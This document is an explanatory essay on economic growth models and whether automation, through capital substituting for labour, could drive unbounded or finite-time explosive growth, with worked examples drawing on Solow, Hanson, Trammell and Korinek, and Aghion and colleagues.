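# Can automation produce unbounded growth? Capital replacing labour and the finite-time explosion in growth models

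## Growth models and the meaning of a finite-time explosion

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies why output per person rises over decades and what determines how fast it rises. In the richest countries, the rate has been remarkably steady. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, which doubles output per person every 35 years and has multiplied it about twentyfold. Electricity, the assembly line and the computer all spread during those years without changing the rate for long. Why has growth stayed near 2 percent, and what would happen to it if machines could do all the work that people now do?

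Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, trace the second question back at least to 1960, when Herbert Simon predicted that artificial intelligence would soon replace all human labour. Simon was wrong about the timing, and economists have only recently worked through the possibility in formal models. Those models start from the standard account of ordinary growth, in which labour is special because a country cannot increase it through investment, as it can with machines.

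### Why investment alone runs out

A production function is a formula that gives an economy's yearly output (Y) from its capital (K, meaning machines and buildings) and its labour (L, meaning human work). Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. They also assume diminishing returns to each input when the other is held fixed. For example, a second computer helps an office worker less than the first did, and a tenth adds very little.

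Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) introduced the model that most later work extends. The leading models at the time, by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, assumed that each worker needs a fixed amount of capital. In such an economy, growth is balanced only at one saving rate, and a small departure from it causes either unemployment or idle capacity to grow. Solow's model removed this instability by letting the ratio of capital to labour vary. The economy then moves towards a steady state in which capital per worker stops changing.

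Each year a country adds a share s of its output Y to its capital stock K and loses a share δ of that stock to wear, so the stock changes by sY − δK. (Solow measured output after subtracting repairs and let the workforce grow, so in his model new workers reduce capital per worker, which plays the same role as wear does here.) Suppose that labour stays at one unit, that machines are a poor replacement for it, and that output is Y = 2K/(1 + K). Suppose also that the country saves 20 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital each year.

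| Capital | Output | New investment | Wear | Net change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 | +0.08 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.88 | 0.38 | 0.75 | −0.38 |

Wear rises in proportion to the capital stock while output rises more and more slowly, so wear eventually equals investment. This happens at 7 units of capital, where growth ends. Saving more raises the limit on output only slightly. A country that saved 40 percent of its output would stop growing at 15 units of capital and an output of 1.88, and one that saved everything would stop at 39 units and 1.95. Output stays below 2 however much capital is added, because one unit of labour can tend only so many machines.

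Lasting growth in this model must come from technology (A), the productivity level that ideas raise. If better methods let each worker do what two did before, the example economy has two effective units of labour and settles at 14 units of capital and an output of 3.5, both double their previous levels. If productivity doubles this way every 35 years, output per person eventually grows at 2 percent a year. Capital grows just as fast, but only because technology improves. This is the textbook answer to the first question above, but it is incomplete because it doesn't explain why ideas have improved so evenly.

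### The elasticity of substitution

How strict the ceiling is depends on how easily capital can replace labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to the other, firms use σ percent more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in a fixed ratio, like left and right shoes.

Trammell and Korinek give everyday examples of elasticities of substitution below and above 1. The elasticity between food and other goods is below 1. When food was scarce, its price was so high that people spent a larger share of their income on it than they do now. The elasticity between factory-made and handmade goods is above 1. As factory goods became plentiful, people switched to them so heavily that their share of spending rose. Likewise, when one input to production becomes abundant, the scarce input's share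 of income rises if the elasticity is below 1 (gross complements), and the abundant input's share rises if it is above 1 (gross substitutes).

The usual formula with a constant elasticity is

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The example above is the case a = ½ and σ = ½, which makes ρ = −1. When σ is exactly 1 the formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α L^(1−α), in which the exponent α is also capital's share of income.

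Once capital is abundant, output depends heavily on σ. Take one unit of labour, 100 units of capital and equal weights on the two inputs. Output is 1.98 if σ is ½, 10 if σ is 1, and about 30 if σ is 2. In the last case, output would still be 25 with no workers. If σ is 1, output can rise without limit as capital increases, but investment alone can't sustain growth, because returns to capital diminish until new investment only replaces what wears out.

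Solow identified the exception in 1956. In one of his paper's worked examples, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2, and if the country saves enough, capital and output per head rise without limit even without technical progress. The AK model, where output is proportional to capital, is the limiting form of that exception. For decades it looked like a curiosity, since measured elasticities did not seem high enough. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in a later edition of their survey, take the present-day elasticity to be no greater than 1, and treat the possibility that AI pushes it above 1 as the central question.

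### Steady growth and steady shares

Observed facts limited the assumptions growth theorists could choose. In 1961 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor listed several "stylized facts" that any model of a capitalist economy ought to reproduce. The two that matter most here are that output per worker grows at a steady rate and that the shares of national income going to the owners of capital (the capital share) and to workers (the labour share) stay about the same.

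Together the two facts rule out many accounts of growth. If an economy grew by accumulating capital, the capital share would shrink with σ below 1; in the example it drops from a half to an eighth as capital rises from 1 to 7. With σ above 1 it would climb towards 100 percent. Technology that multiplies labour avoids both outcomes, because capital and effective labour then grow at the same rate and neither becomes scarce. The facts are also hard to reconcile with a simple model in which automation always raises growth and the capital share. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), point out that machines have been taking over human tasks for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip, so such a model would have predicted that both rose throughout the twentieth century.

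Kaldor offered almost no data for his facts and claimed only the freedom to start from broad tendencies. Smith (2019), in *The Great Ratios in economics*, quotes Solow's verdict that they are certainly stylized, "though it is possible to question whether they are facts". Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, found that flat trends describe most of the American and British series since the Second World War reasonably well. However, growth in output per worker has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, and the US labour share has fallen since 1990. The British share dipped but then returned to its usual two-thirds.

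The American labour share has continued to fall, reaching 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. That is the lowest since the series began in 1947, and down from 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. If machines became good substitutes for labour across the economy, Trammell and Korinek would expect the labour share to plummet and growth to jump. So far the share has fallen, but growth has not jumped. Business productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This measures output per hour, not per person, but it is hardly a sign of take-off.

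### Four kinds of growth path

"Explosive growth" can refer to mathematically very different paths. The familiar one is exponential growth, in which the growth rate is constant and each doubling takes the same amount of time. The growth rate can also rise and then level off at a higher value. The Industrial Revolution roughly followed this path, raising world growth from near zero to over 2 percent.

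The other two have no upper limit on the growth rate. Aghion and colleagues call them Type I and Type II explosions. In a Type I explosion, or unbounded acceleration, the growth rate rises without bound but output is still finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, or finite-time explosion, output exceeds every finite number before some fixed date. Writers on the "technological singularity" often leave it unclear which they mean. Aghion and colleagues read the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge as predicting a Type II explosion and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, with his date of 2045, as predicting a Type I explosion.

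A single equation shows where a finite date can come from. Let x be a quantity that helps to produce more of itself, as technology does when existing ideas make new ones easier to find, and suppose

dx/dt = c·x^(1+ε)

where c is a positive constant. Dividing by x gives the growth rate, g = c·x^ε. If ε is zero, the growth rate is just c and x grows exponentially. If ε is negative, growth slows as x rises. If ε is positive, every increase in x speeds up the next one.

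To solve it, move the x terms to one side, x^(−1−ε) dx = c dt, and integrate from the starting value x₀ at time 0:

x^(−ε) = x₀^(−ε) − ε·c·t

The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at T = 1/(ε·c·x₀^ε). As x^(−ε) goes to zero, x goes to infinity. And since c·x₀^ε is the growth rate at the start, g₀, the date simplifies to

T = 1/(ε·g₀)

With initial growth of 2 percent, x becomes infinite after 50 years if ε = 1, 100 years if ε = 0.5, and 500 years if ε = 0.1. Any positive ε produces an explosion in the mathematical sense, but when ε is small, the explosion is so far off that knowing the model has one is of very little use to a planner.

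Doubling times show why growth can explode in finite time. At ε = 1, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25. Because each takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Under unbounded acceleration, doubling times also shrink, but more slowly. If growth starts at 2 percent and the growth rate itself grows by 2 percent a year, the first doublings take about 26, 17 and 13 years. Later ones shorten roughly like the series 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, whose sum has no limit, so output never becomes infinite in finite time.

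The table below compares the four paths. All begin at 2 percent. The second closes 2 percent of the remaining gap to a 4 percent ceiling each year, the third is the accelerating path just described, and the fourth has ε = 0.5.

| Growth rate in year | 0 | 50 | 90 | 99 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Rising but bounded | 2% | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
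| Unbounded acceleration | 2% | 5.4% | 12% | 14% | 40% |
| Finite-time explosion | 2% | 4% | 20% | 200% | none: infinite at year 100 |

In year 50, halfway to its explosion, the fourth economy is growing more slowly than the third. A statistician could not tell from the growth rate alone which path was which, and would need to know the equation behind it. No one in this literature expects to see the last column. Trammell and Korinek regard both infinite output and endless exponential growth as physically impossible, so the practical question is how long an economy might follow such a curve before something else stops it.

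We can also run the equation backwards and compare it with past growth. If ε had been 0.5 all along and growth is 2 percent today, then growth was 1 percent a century ago and 0.8 percent 150 years ago. The American figures instead show about 2 percent throughout, so ε at the economic frontier was close to zero over that period. The countdowns of 50 and 100 years would therefore start only if something raised ε, and their length would depend on the growth rate at that moment. Economists use models of full automation to study whether replacing people with machines would raise ε.

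## When capital alone can keep output growing

A country can grow forever by investing, without new ideas, if machines substitute well enough for workers (that is, if the elasticity of substitution is high enough). This also depends on how much the country saves and how much each machine produces. Growth keeps speeding up if machines keep improving. However, replacing people in production leaves ε, the exponent that determines whether growth explodes, at zero, so output stays finite at every date.

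### The growth threshold

Take the constant-elasticity formula again, now with ω for the weight on capital so that it can't be confused with the technology level A:

Y = [ωK^ρ + (1 − ω)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Dividing by K gives the output of each unit of capital:

Y/K = [ω + (1 − ω)(L/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If the workforce is fixed and capital accumulates, L/K falls towards zero. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the second term in the brackets grows without limit and output per unit of capital falls towards zero. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the second term vanishes and output per unit of capital falls only to a floor of ω^(1/ρ).

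The capital stock grows at the rate s·(Y/K) − δ, which is new investment less wear. Growth therefore never ends if

s·ω^(1/ρ) > δ

Suppose σ is 2, so ρ is ½ and the floor is ω². The country has one worker and saves 25 percent of its output, and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. The table compares two values of ω.

| Capital | Output per unit of capital, ω = 0.4 | Growth of capital | Output per unit of capital, ω = 0.6 | Growth of capital |
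|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 20% | 1.00 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 3.7% | 0.53 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.3% | 0.41 | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | −0.6% | 0.38 | 4.4% |
| Limit | 0.16 | −1% | 0.36 | 4% |

At ω = 0.4, investment at the floor would add only 4 percent to the capital stock while 5 percent wears out. Growth therefore stops before the economy reaches the floor, at about 161 units of capital and 32 of output. At ω = 0.6, investment adds 9 percent even at the floor, and the economy grows by at least 4 percent a year forever. An elasticity above 1 is therefore necessary for unending growth in this model, but not sufficient.

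Solow's example from 1956 is the same calculation in other letters. His production function was (a√K + √L)², and output per head rises forever if sa² exceeds the growth rate of the workforce. Half a century later, de La Grandville (2007), in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, turned the condition round and asked how high σ must be at a given saving rate. With wear in place of workforce growth, his answer becomes

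σ > 1/[1 + ln ω / ln(s/δ)]

In the example, σ must exceed 1.47 if ω is 0.6 and 2.32 if ω is 0.4.

The economist John Pitchford worked through every elasticity from zero to infinity in a 1960 paper, which appears in Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky's *Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics* (2004). Contrary to the standard view, he concluded that above the threshold, saving more raises the long-run growth rate, not just the level of output. If the economy with ω = 0.6 saved 30 percent instead of 25 percent, its long-run growth would rise from 4 percent to 5.8 percent. The other economy could escape stagnation by saving more than 31 percent.

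Pitchford also proved that the long-run growth rate is the lowest on the whole path. An economy reaches that rate only after infinite time, but because the rate is a minimum, growth in any particular century must be at least that fast. He cautioned that economists didn't know σ, and that even if they did, they would also need to know the weight on capital to apply the result.

The constant-elasticity formula is only one way to meet the condition. Solow had already sketched economies in which investment per worker always exceeds the amount needed to equip new workers, whatever the exact formula. In 1990 Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli generalized the point in *A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth*, where households choose how much to save. Capital alone can keep output growing if the return on an extra unit of capital never falls below a sufficiently high floor.

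### Perfect substitutes

The limiting case is an infinite σ, where machines can replace workers in every use at a fixed rate:

Y = AK + BL

Here B is the output of a worker and A is the output of a unit of capital. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. Once capital is abundant, the workers' contribution is negligible and output grows at the rate sA − δ, as in the AK model. If A is 0.4 and the saving rate and depreciation are as before, growth settles at 5 percent a year.

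Even perfect substitution doesn't guarantee growth, because A, the output that each unit of capital adds, may be too low. In a rich country, capital is worth roughly three years of output and earns about a third of income, so each unit of capital earns about 0.11 units of output a year. If machines became perfect substitutes for workers but each new unit still added only 0.11, saving a quarter of output would eventually add 2.8 percent a year to the capital stock while 5 percent wore out, and growth would stop. For growth to last, machines would have to be cheap or productive enough that each unit of capital yielded more than 0.2, nearly double the present figure.

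Trammell and Korinek point out that firms now gain most from technology that makes labour more productive, since labour is the scarce input. Once capital alone can keep output growing, firms gain more by improving capital. Suppose they raise A by 2 percent a year, which takes it from 0.4 to 0.8 in 35 years. Output then grows at a rate of 2 percent plus sA − δ, because machines are getting better and there are more of them.

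| Year | A | Growth of capital | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 5% | 7% |
| 35 | 0.8 | 15% | 17% |
| 70 | 1.6 | 35% | 37% |
| 105 | 3.2 | 75% | 77% |

Output multiplies about 50-fold in the first 35 years and about 8,000-fold in the next 35. It is still finite at every date, so Aghion and colleagues class this case as a Type I explosion, or unbounded acceleration.

Output stays finite because A rises at a rate that does not depend on the size of the economy. Doubling the capital roughly doubles output but does not make the economy grow faster, because the extra capital does not speed up the improvement of machines. In the equation dx/dt = c·x^(1+ε), c rises but ε is still zero. A finite-time explosion also requires the pace of improvement to increase with the size of the economy, as it could if machines also did research.

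Growth can accelerate even when capital is an imperfect substitute for labour. *The Elasticity of Substitution and Endogenous Growth* (Leung, 2003) models households that choose how much to save while technology improves at a steady rate. To keep the return on capital constant, capital per worker has to grow at σ (the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour) times the rate of technical progress, divided by the labour share. If σ is above 1, the labour share shrinks towards zero as capital accumulates, so the required growth rate rises without limit and the economy can never settle into steady growth.

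### When costly robots become worth building

Engineers might be able to build a machine that does everything a worker does long before it is cheap enough for firms to use. Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), modelled the point at which firms start using such machines. Trammell and Korinek give a simplified version of the argument in which rising wages are enough to make firms adopt them.

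In their version, a firm can spend its money on equipment, which helps workers, or on robots, which replace them. Before there are any robots, output is Cobb-Douglas, so a unit of equipment earns αY/K and a worker earns (1 − α)Y/L. Suppose a robot costs P, does the work of one person, and wears out as fast as equipment does. It is worth building once a worker's wage exceeds what the same money would earn as equipment:

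(1 − α)Y/L > P·αY/K, or K/L > P·α/(1 − α)

If α is one third, a robot becomes profitable when capital per worker reaches half the robot's price. Suppose capital per worker is $200,000 and grows by 2 percent a year. A $10 million robot becomes profitable in about 160 years, when capital per worker reaches $5 million. A $1 million robot becomes profitable in about 46 years.

From then on firms build robots alongside equipment, and output is proportional to capital plus a term for the remaining human work. The economy has become the perfect-substitutes case without any change in what machines can do. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth and a falling labour share are likely at some point, even if AI improves slowly. The argument assumes that wages keep rising until the switch and that machines can do every essential task at some finite price. The second assumption is much stronger,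 because if people alone can do even one essential task, robots can't take over completely, however high wages go.

Hanson's own model adds a second cause, the falling price of computers. He assumed that this price halves every two years, the population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology improves by 1 percent a year. With these assumptions, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year before machines replace workers and by 45 percent a year afterwards, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

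Hanson called his parameter values conservative, and his assumption that doubling all inputs less than doubles output is conservative, because it rules out acceleration. But nearly all of the jump in growth comes from the falling price of computers. If the price halved every ten years, his formula would give growth of about 12 percent after the switch, and if it stopped falling, about 4 percent. The model is therefore better evidence that growth depends heavily on the cost of machines once they do the work than it is for any particular growth rate.

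### Machines that build machines

Machines may be able to keep growth going even if they replace people in only one part of the economy, the part that makes machines. Suppose that machines reproduce without human help, while workers and machines together make the goods that people consume:

dK/dt = sAK − δK

C = [(1 − s)K]^α L^(1−α)

Here C is consumption and s is the share of machines that make more machines. No human labour enters the first equation, so there are no diminishing returns to using capital to produce more capital. If the stock of machines grows by 9 percent a year and α is one third, consumption grows by 3 percent a year forever, with no new technology. Workers still receive two thirds of spending on consumer goods, so capital can drive growth without a falling labour share.

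Trammell and Korinek treat this as a technical possibility and set it aside, because it relies on an elasticity of exactly 1 in consumer goods. If the elasticity is above 1, the labour share falls after all, and if it is below 1, consumption stalls however many machines there are, unless technology makes workers more productive.

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, studied self-reproducing machines in a much more general economy, with many goods and with workers who can retrain. They distinguish ordinary machines from robots. Each sector combines machines with tasks, and either people or robots can perform each task. Their central assumption is a "self-replication condition" on the robot sector. A simple case shows what it means. Suppose that a year of robot work takes one unit of machine services and b years of other robots' work to produce.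 If p is the price of robot work and a unit of machine services costs 1, then

p = 1 + bp, so p = 1/(1 − b)

If b is ½, robot work costs twice as much as machine services. If b is 1 or more, robots use up at least as much robot work as they supply, so making them will always take people.

When the condition holds, the price of robots can't rise much above the price of machines. As the country accumulates capital, both become cheaper relative to human workers, and automation becomes profitable in one sector after another. Ray and Mookherjee's result doesn't require technical progress. It also doesn't require a high elasticity of substitution between capital and labour within each sector, because robots replace people inside tasks while other machines complement those tasks. A low measured elasticity between today's machines and workers therefore doesn't rule out this kind of growth.

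The process can be slow. At any date, some sectors may still employ people, and workers can keep moving into them. Ray and Mookherjee show that the labour share still tends to zero if richer households keep dividing their spending among goods in stable proportions, because demand for human-made goods then grows too slowly to absorb everyone's skills. The share could stay positive if spending shifted towards goods that need people, if some sectors could never automate, or if workers could keep raising their skills without changing occupation.

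### Would people keep saving?

This growth continues only if people keep investing, and Pitchford doubted that they would. He wrote that as capital per worker rose towards infinity, the return on capital would become fairly low and entrepreneurs would lose enthusiasm. Solow had considered the same possibility four years earlier and noted that saving stops only if the return falls far enough, which cannot happen with some production functions.

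With σ above 1, the return on an extra unit of capital falls toward the same floor as output per unit of capital, ω^(1/ρ). For a country that saves a quarter of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, the growth condition holds only if that floor is above 20 percent a year. That leaves a return of more than 15 percent after wear, which few investors would consider low. Pitchford's doubt therefore applies mainly to economies that could meet the condition only by saving most of their income.

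High returns could also weaken saving, since people who expect to be rich have less reason to put money aside. Trammell and Korinek answer with the standard condition for a saver who plans ahead. Such a person saves until a unit of consumption today is worth exactly as much as what it would yield later, which implies

growth of consumption = (return on capital − impatience)/η

where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A high η means that people are reluctant to save for a richer future.

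Suppose η is 10, meaning people are very reluctant to shift consumption over time, and impatience is 3 percent a year. In the AK model with A = 0.4, the return on capital after wear is 35 percent and consumption grows by 3.2 percent a year, which requires the country to save about 20 percent of its output. With A = 0.8, the return is 75 percent and consumption growth more than doubles to 7.2 percent, even though the saving rate falls to about 15 percent. Trammell and Korinek show that if A keeps rising, no fixed value of η makes saving fall fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating. To prevent it, η would have to rise quickly and without limit as people get richer.

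This reply assumes savers who live forever, or who care about their descendants as they do about themselves. Without that assumption, the objection is much stronger. In *Finite lifetimes and growth* (1992), Jones and Manuelli studied an economy in which people work when young and live off their capital when old. If the same technology makes consumer goods and capital, and returns to scale don't increase, long-run growth is zero. The young have to buy the entire capital stock out of their wages, and they can't afford one that keeps growing. With Y = AK + BL, for example, each young worker earns B, so capital can never exceed B per young worker, however large A is.

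Sachs et al. found that better robots can even make such an economy poorer. The robots cut the wages of the workers they compete with, so those workers save less, and after a generation total output can fall. They found this most likely when people discount the future heavily and robots are close substitutes for workers.

I would not want to dismiss this case as a curiosity, but it rests on owners who consume all their capital before they die.

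If A is 0.4, owners need to reinvest only a little over an eighth of their capital income for the capital stock to grow faster than it wears out. Ray and Mookherjee's result holds even if only a fraction of households are that patient. Trammell and Korinek also cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital income. If so, automation would raise total saving by shifting income to those who save more.

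*Finite Lifetimes and Growth* (1992) describes two ways to restore growth. A modest tax on capital income can do so if the government gives the proceeds to the young, although a high enough tax reduces growth again. Growth also returns if capital goods keep getting cheaper fast enough, because the young can then buy more of them with the same wages. Machines that build machines could bring prices down this way.

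In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) define "breakaway" as the point at which saving from the income of capital and artificial labour covers all the investment that further automation requires. Suppose that this investment takes 20 percent of output and that the owners of capital and artificial labour save 30 percent of their income. If they receive 40 percent of output, their saving provides 12 percent of output, and workers' saving has to cover the other 8. Breakaway comes when owners receive two thirds of output, because their saving then covers the full 20 percent.

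Before that point, automating too fast can cut wages and so reduce the funds available for further automation. But Edhan and Hellman also find that automation can bring breakaway closer even when it lowers output slightly, because it shifts income towards the owners whose saving funds it. Their model assumes a fixed saving rate for each kind of income, so it doesn't test whether owners would keep saving. It does show that a shortage of saving could delay the transition without preventing it.

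### Wages and the labour share

Output per person can grow without limit while wages rise slowly, stay flat or fall. The next table compares an elasticity of 2 with perfect substitution. Both economies have one worker, a weight of 0.6 on capital and the same starting point.

| Capital | Output, σ = 2 | Wage | Labour share | Output, perfect substitutes | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
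| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 40% | 1 | 0.40 | 40% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 17% | 6.4 | 0.40 | 6% |
| 100 | 41 | 2.56 | 6% | 60 | 0.40 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 375 | 7.75 | 2% | 600 | 0.40 | 0.07% |

The labour share tends to zero under both perfect and imperfect substitution, but the wage behaves differently. Under perfect substitution, a worker adds B to output regardless of the number of machines, so the wage stays constant. Under imperfect substitution, more capital raises the amount each extra worker adds to output, and the wage grows 1/σ times as fast as output. If σ is 2 and output grows by 4 percent a year, wages rise by 2 percent a year, no faster than American output per person has risen in the past.

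Adding more capital can't lower the wage in either economy. Trammell and Korinek show that this holds whenever there are only two inputs, returns to scale are constant and returns to capital don't increase. But better robots can lower the wage by drawing capital away from the equipment that workers use. In their example, one sector uses only robots and another combines workers with equipment. Owners move capital between the two until it earns the same return in both.

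Suppose there are ten units of capital per worker, B is 1 and the exponent on equipment is one third. If a unit of robots yields 0.1 a year, owners leave 6.1 units of equipment with each worker, who earns 1.22. If robots improve and yield 0.4, owners leave only 0.76 units, and the wage falls by half to 0.61, even though output per worker more than doubles, from 2.2 to 4.6. For wages to rise in this economy, the technology that helps workers must improve more than half as fast as the robots do. Similarly, in Hanson's model, wages fall as fast as computer prices after the switch and might drop below what a person needs to live.

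People's incomes would then depend on how much capital they own. Hanson notes that average human income could still rise rapidly if people kept a constant fraction of all capital. But the IMF (2016) warned that robots would make incomes ever more unequal, because capital ownership is already much more unequal than income in every country.

Some demand for human work might survive because customers want a person to do it. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, and observe that people still spend heavily on horses and sailboats long after engines replaced them. In Hanson's model, if such work still accounts for 5 percent of output, wages rise along with output even after machines do every other job. Output then doubles every 27 months, compared with every 18 without it.

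## How tasks that need people hold output back

An elasticity of substitution between capital and labour treats all human work as a single input, which machines replace well or badly. In practice, machines take over work piece by piece. A bakery can buy a mixing machine and still need someone to serve its customers. Economists model this by dividing production into tasks and letting machines take over more of them as technology improves. Growth then depends on how much production relies on the tasks that machines can't yet do.

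### Automation as a larger exponent on capital

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, supplied the model that much of this work builds on. In the simplified version that Aghion and colleagues use, output is a product of many tasks:

Y = A·X₁^α₁·X₂^α₂ ··· Xₙ^αₙ, where the exponents add up to 1

One unit of capital produces one unit of any task that machines can do, and one unit of labour produces one unit of any other task. When firms divide their capital and labour among the tasks as productively as possible, the formula for output reduces, apart from a constant, to the Cobb-Douglas function Y = AK^α L^(1−α). The exponent α is now the sum of the exponents on the tasks that machines do, so it rises whenever machines take over another task.

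A higher α raises growth because investment turns part of output into more capital. In the long run capital grows as fast as output. If technology improves at the rate g, output therefore grows at g plus α times its own growth rate, which gives

growth of output = g/(1 − α)

If technology improves by 1.33 percent a year, growth is 2 percent when α is one third, 4 percent when it is two thirds and 13 percent when it is nine tenths.

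Zeira wanted to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. In his model, only countries with high productivity adopt machines that save labour but require more capital, and adopting them widens those countries' lead. As an account of growth over time, the model conflicts with Kaldor's facts because automation raises both growth and the capital share. It also implies that if the output of any one task became infinite, total output would too, however little people produced of everything else.

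### Tasks as gross complements

Aghion and colleagues remove both problems by assuming that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. A task that stays scarce then limits total output, however abundant everything else becomes. From here on, σ is the elasticity between tasks, not the one between capital and labour as a whole.

Let f be the share of tasks that machines do. If firms spread capital evenly over these tasks and labour evenly over the rest, each automated task gets K/f units of capital and each human task gets L/(1 − f) units of labour. Output is

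Y = A[f(K/f)^ρ + (1 − f)(L/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Collecting the terms in f gives the familiar constant-elasticity formula, with a multiplier on each input:

Y = A[(BK)^ρ + (CL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

B = (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)) and C = (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

When f rises, C rises and B falls. Automation therefore has the same effect as a technology that makes workers more productive and capital less productive, because firms must spread the same capital over more tasks while workers can concentrate on fewer. If tasks are gross complements, spreading capital more thinly matters more than using it in more tasks.

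In an economy with σ = ½, A = 1, one worker and nine units of capital, B and C are both 4 when machines do half of the tasks. The economy then has 36 effective units of capital, 4 of labour and an output of 3.6. When machines do three quarters of the tasks, it has 16 effective units of each and an output of 8. Effective labour quadruples because only half as many tasks need the worker and each gets twice as much of the worker's time.

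As capital grows without limit, the term in BK disappears from the formula and output approaches a ceiling of A·C·L, which is finite as long as people do any share of the tasks. The table shows this ceiling for one worker and A = 1.

| Share of tasks that machines do | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible output, σ = 0.3 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 27 | 720 |
| Highest possible output, σ = 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 10,000 |

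These ceilings are high, so an economy could grow quickly for a long time before it came near one. But investment alone can't take it past that ceiling. Growth can only continue beyond it if machines take over more tasks or people get better at the ones they keep.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly come to dominate it, a pattern known as Baumol's cost disease. In agriculture, the standard example, productivity has risen enormously while the share of output has fallen towards zero.

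Suppose that people want manufactured goods and personal care in equal amounts, and that a unit of either takes an hour of work. If productivity in manufacturing doubles three times while productivity in care stays the same, the time needed for one unit of each falls from 2 hours to 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125. The first doubling raises total output by 33 percent, the second by 20 percent and the third by 11 percent. Care's share of total costs rises from 50 percent to 89 percent. Output can never more than double, however productive manufacturing becomes, because each unit of care still takes an hour of work.

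In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the same mechanism holds down the income of machine owners:

capital share / labour share = (f/(1 − f))^(1/σ) · (K/L)^ρ

Automation raises capital's share of income, while capital accumulation lowers it because ρ is negative. In the example with one worker and nine units of capital, raising f from 50 to 75 percent lifts the capital share from 10 to 50 percent. Doubling the capital at f = 50 percent instead cuts the share from 10 to about 5 percent, because the price of machine services more than halves.

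Computers seem to have followed this pattern. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. If computing were a gross substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen as it became abundant.

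### Steady growth on the way to full automation

In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, growth and the labour share both stabilise even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent. Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth settles at 2 percent, and the capital share rises gradually from zero before levelling off near one third.

For example, suppose σ is ½, so that C equals 1/(1 − f)², and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. People do half of all tasks after about 70 years, a tenth after 230 and a hundredth after 460. C grows by 2 percent a year throughout, and B falls towards 1. The economy comes to behave like Solow's model with technology that makes labour 2 percent more effective each year, and it grows steadily for the same reason.

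Once B has reached 1, the capital share equals (K/Y)^ρ. In steady growth, K/Y is the saving rate divided by the sum of the growth and depreciation rates. If a country saves 21 percent of its output, grows 2 percent a year and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, K/Y is 0.21/0.07 = 3. With ρ = −1, the capital share is then one third. When machines do 99 percent of the tasks, workers still earn two thirds of all income by doing the other 1 percent, because those tasks are essential and machines have made everything else cheap.

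This balance fails if automation is too fast. The capital share then approaches 100 percent and the economy becomes an AK model, a point that Aghion and colleagues credit to the economist Pascual Restrepo. In the example, this happens if machines take over more than 8 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Effective labour would then grow by more than 16 percent a year. Capital can't grow that fast, because once nearly all output comes from capital, saving 21 percent of output increases the capital stock by at most 16 percent a year.

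The simulation also leaves out every technical change except automation itself. Aghion and colleagues concede that this is too extreme, since farmers went from the plough to the tractor and then to the combine harvester, all after machines had taken over the task. If machines keep improving, growth stays balanced only if they improve exactly as fast as automation dilutes the capital stock. In a second simulation general technology improves by 2 percent a year, and automation proceeds at just the pace that keeps the capital share constant. The growth rate now obeys

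growth of output = growth of A + f·(growth of K)

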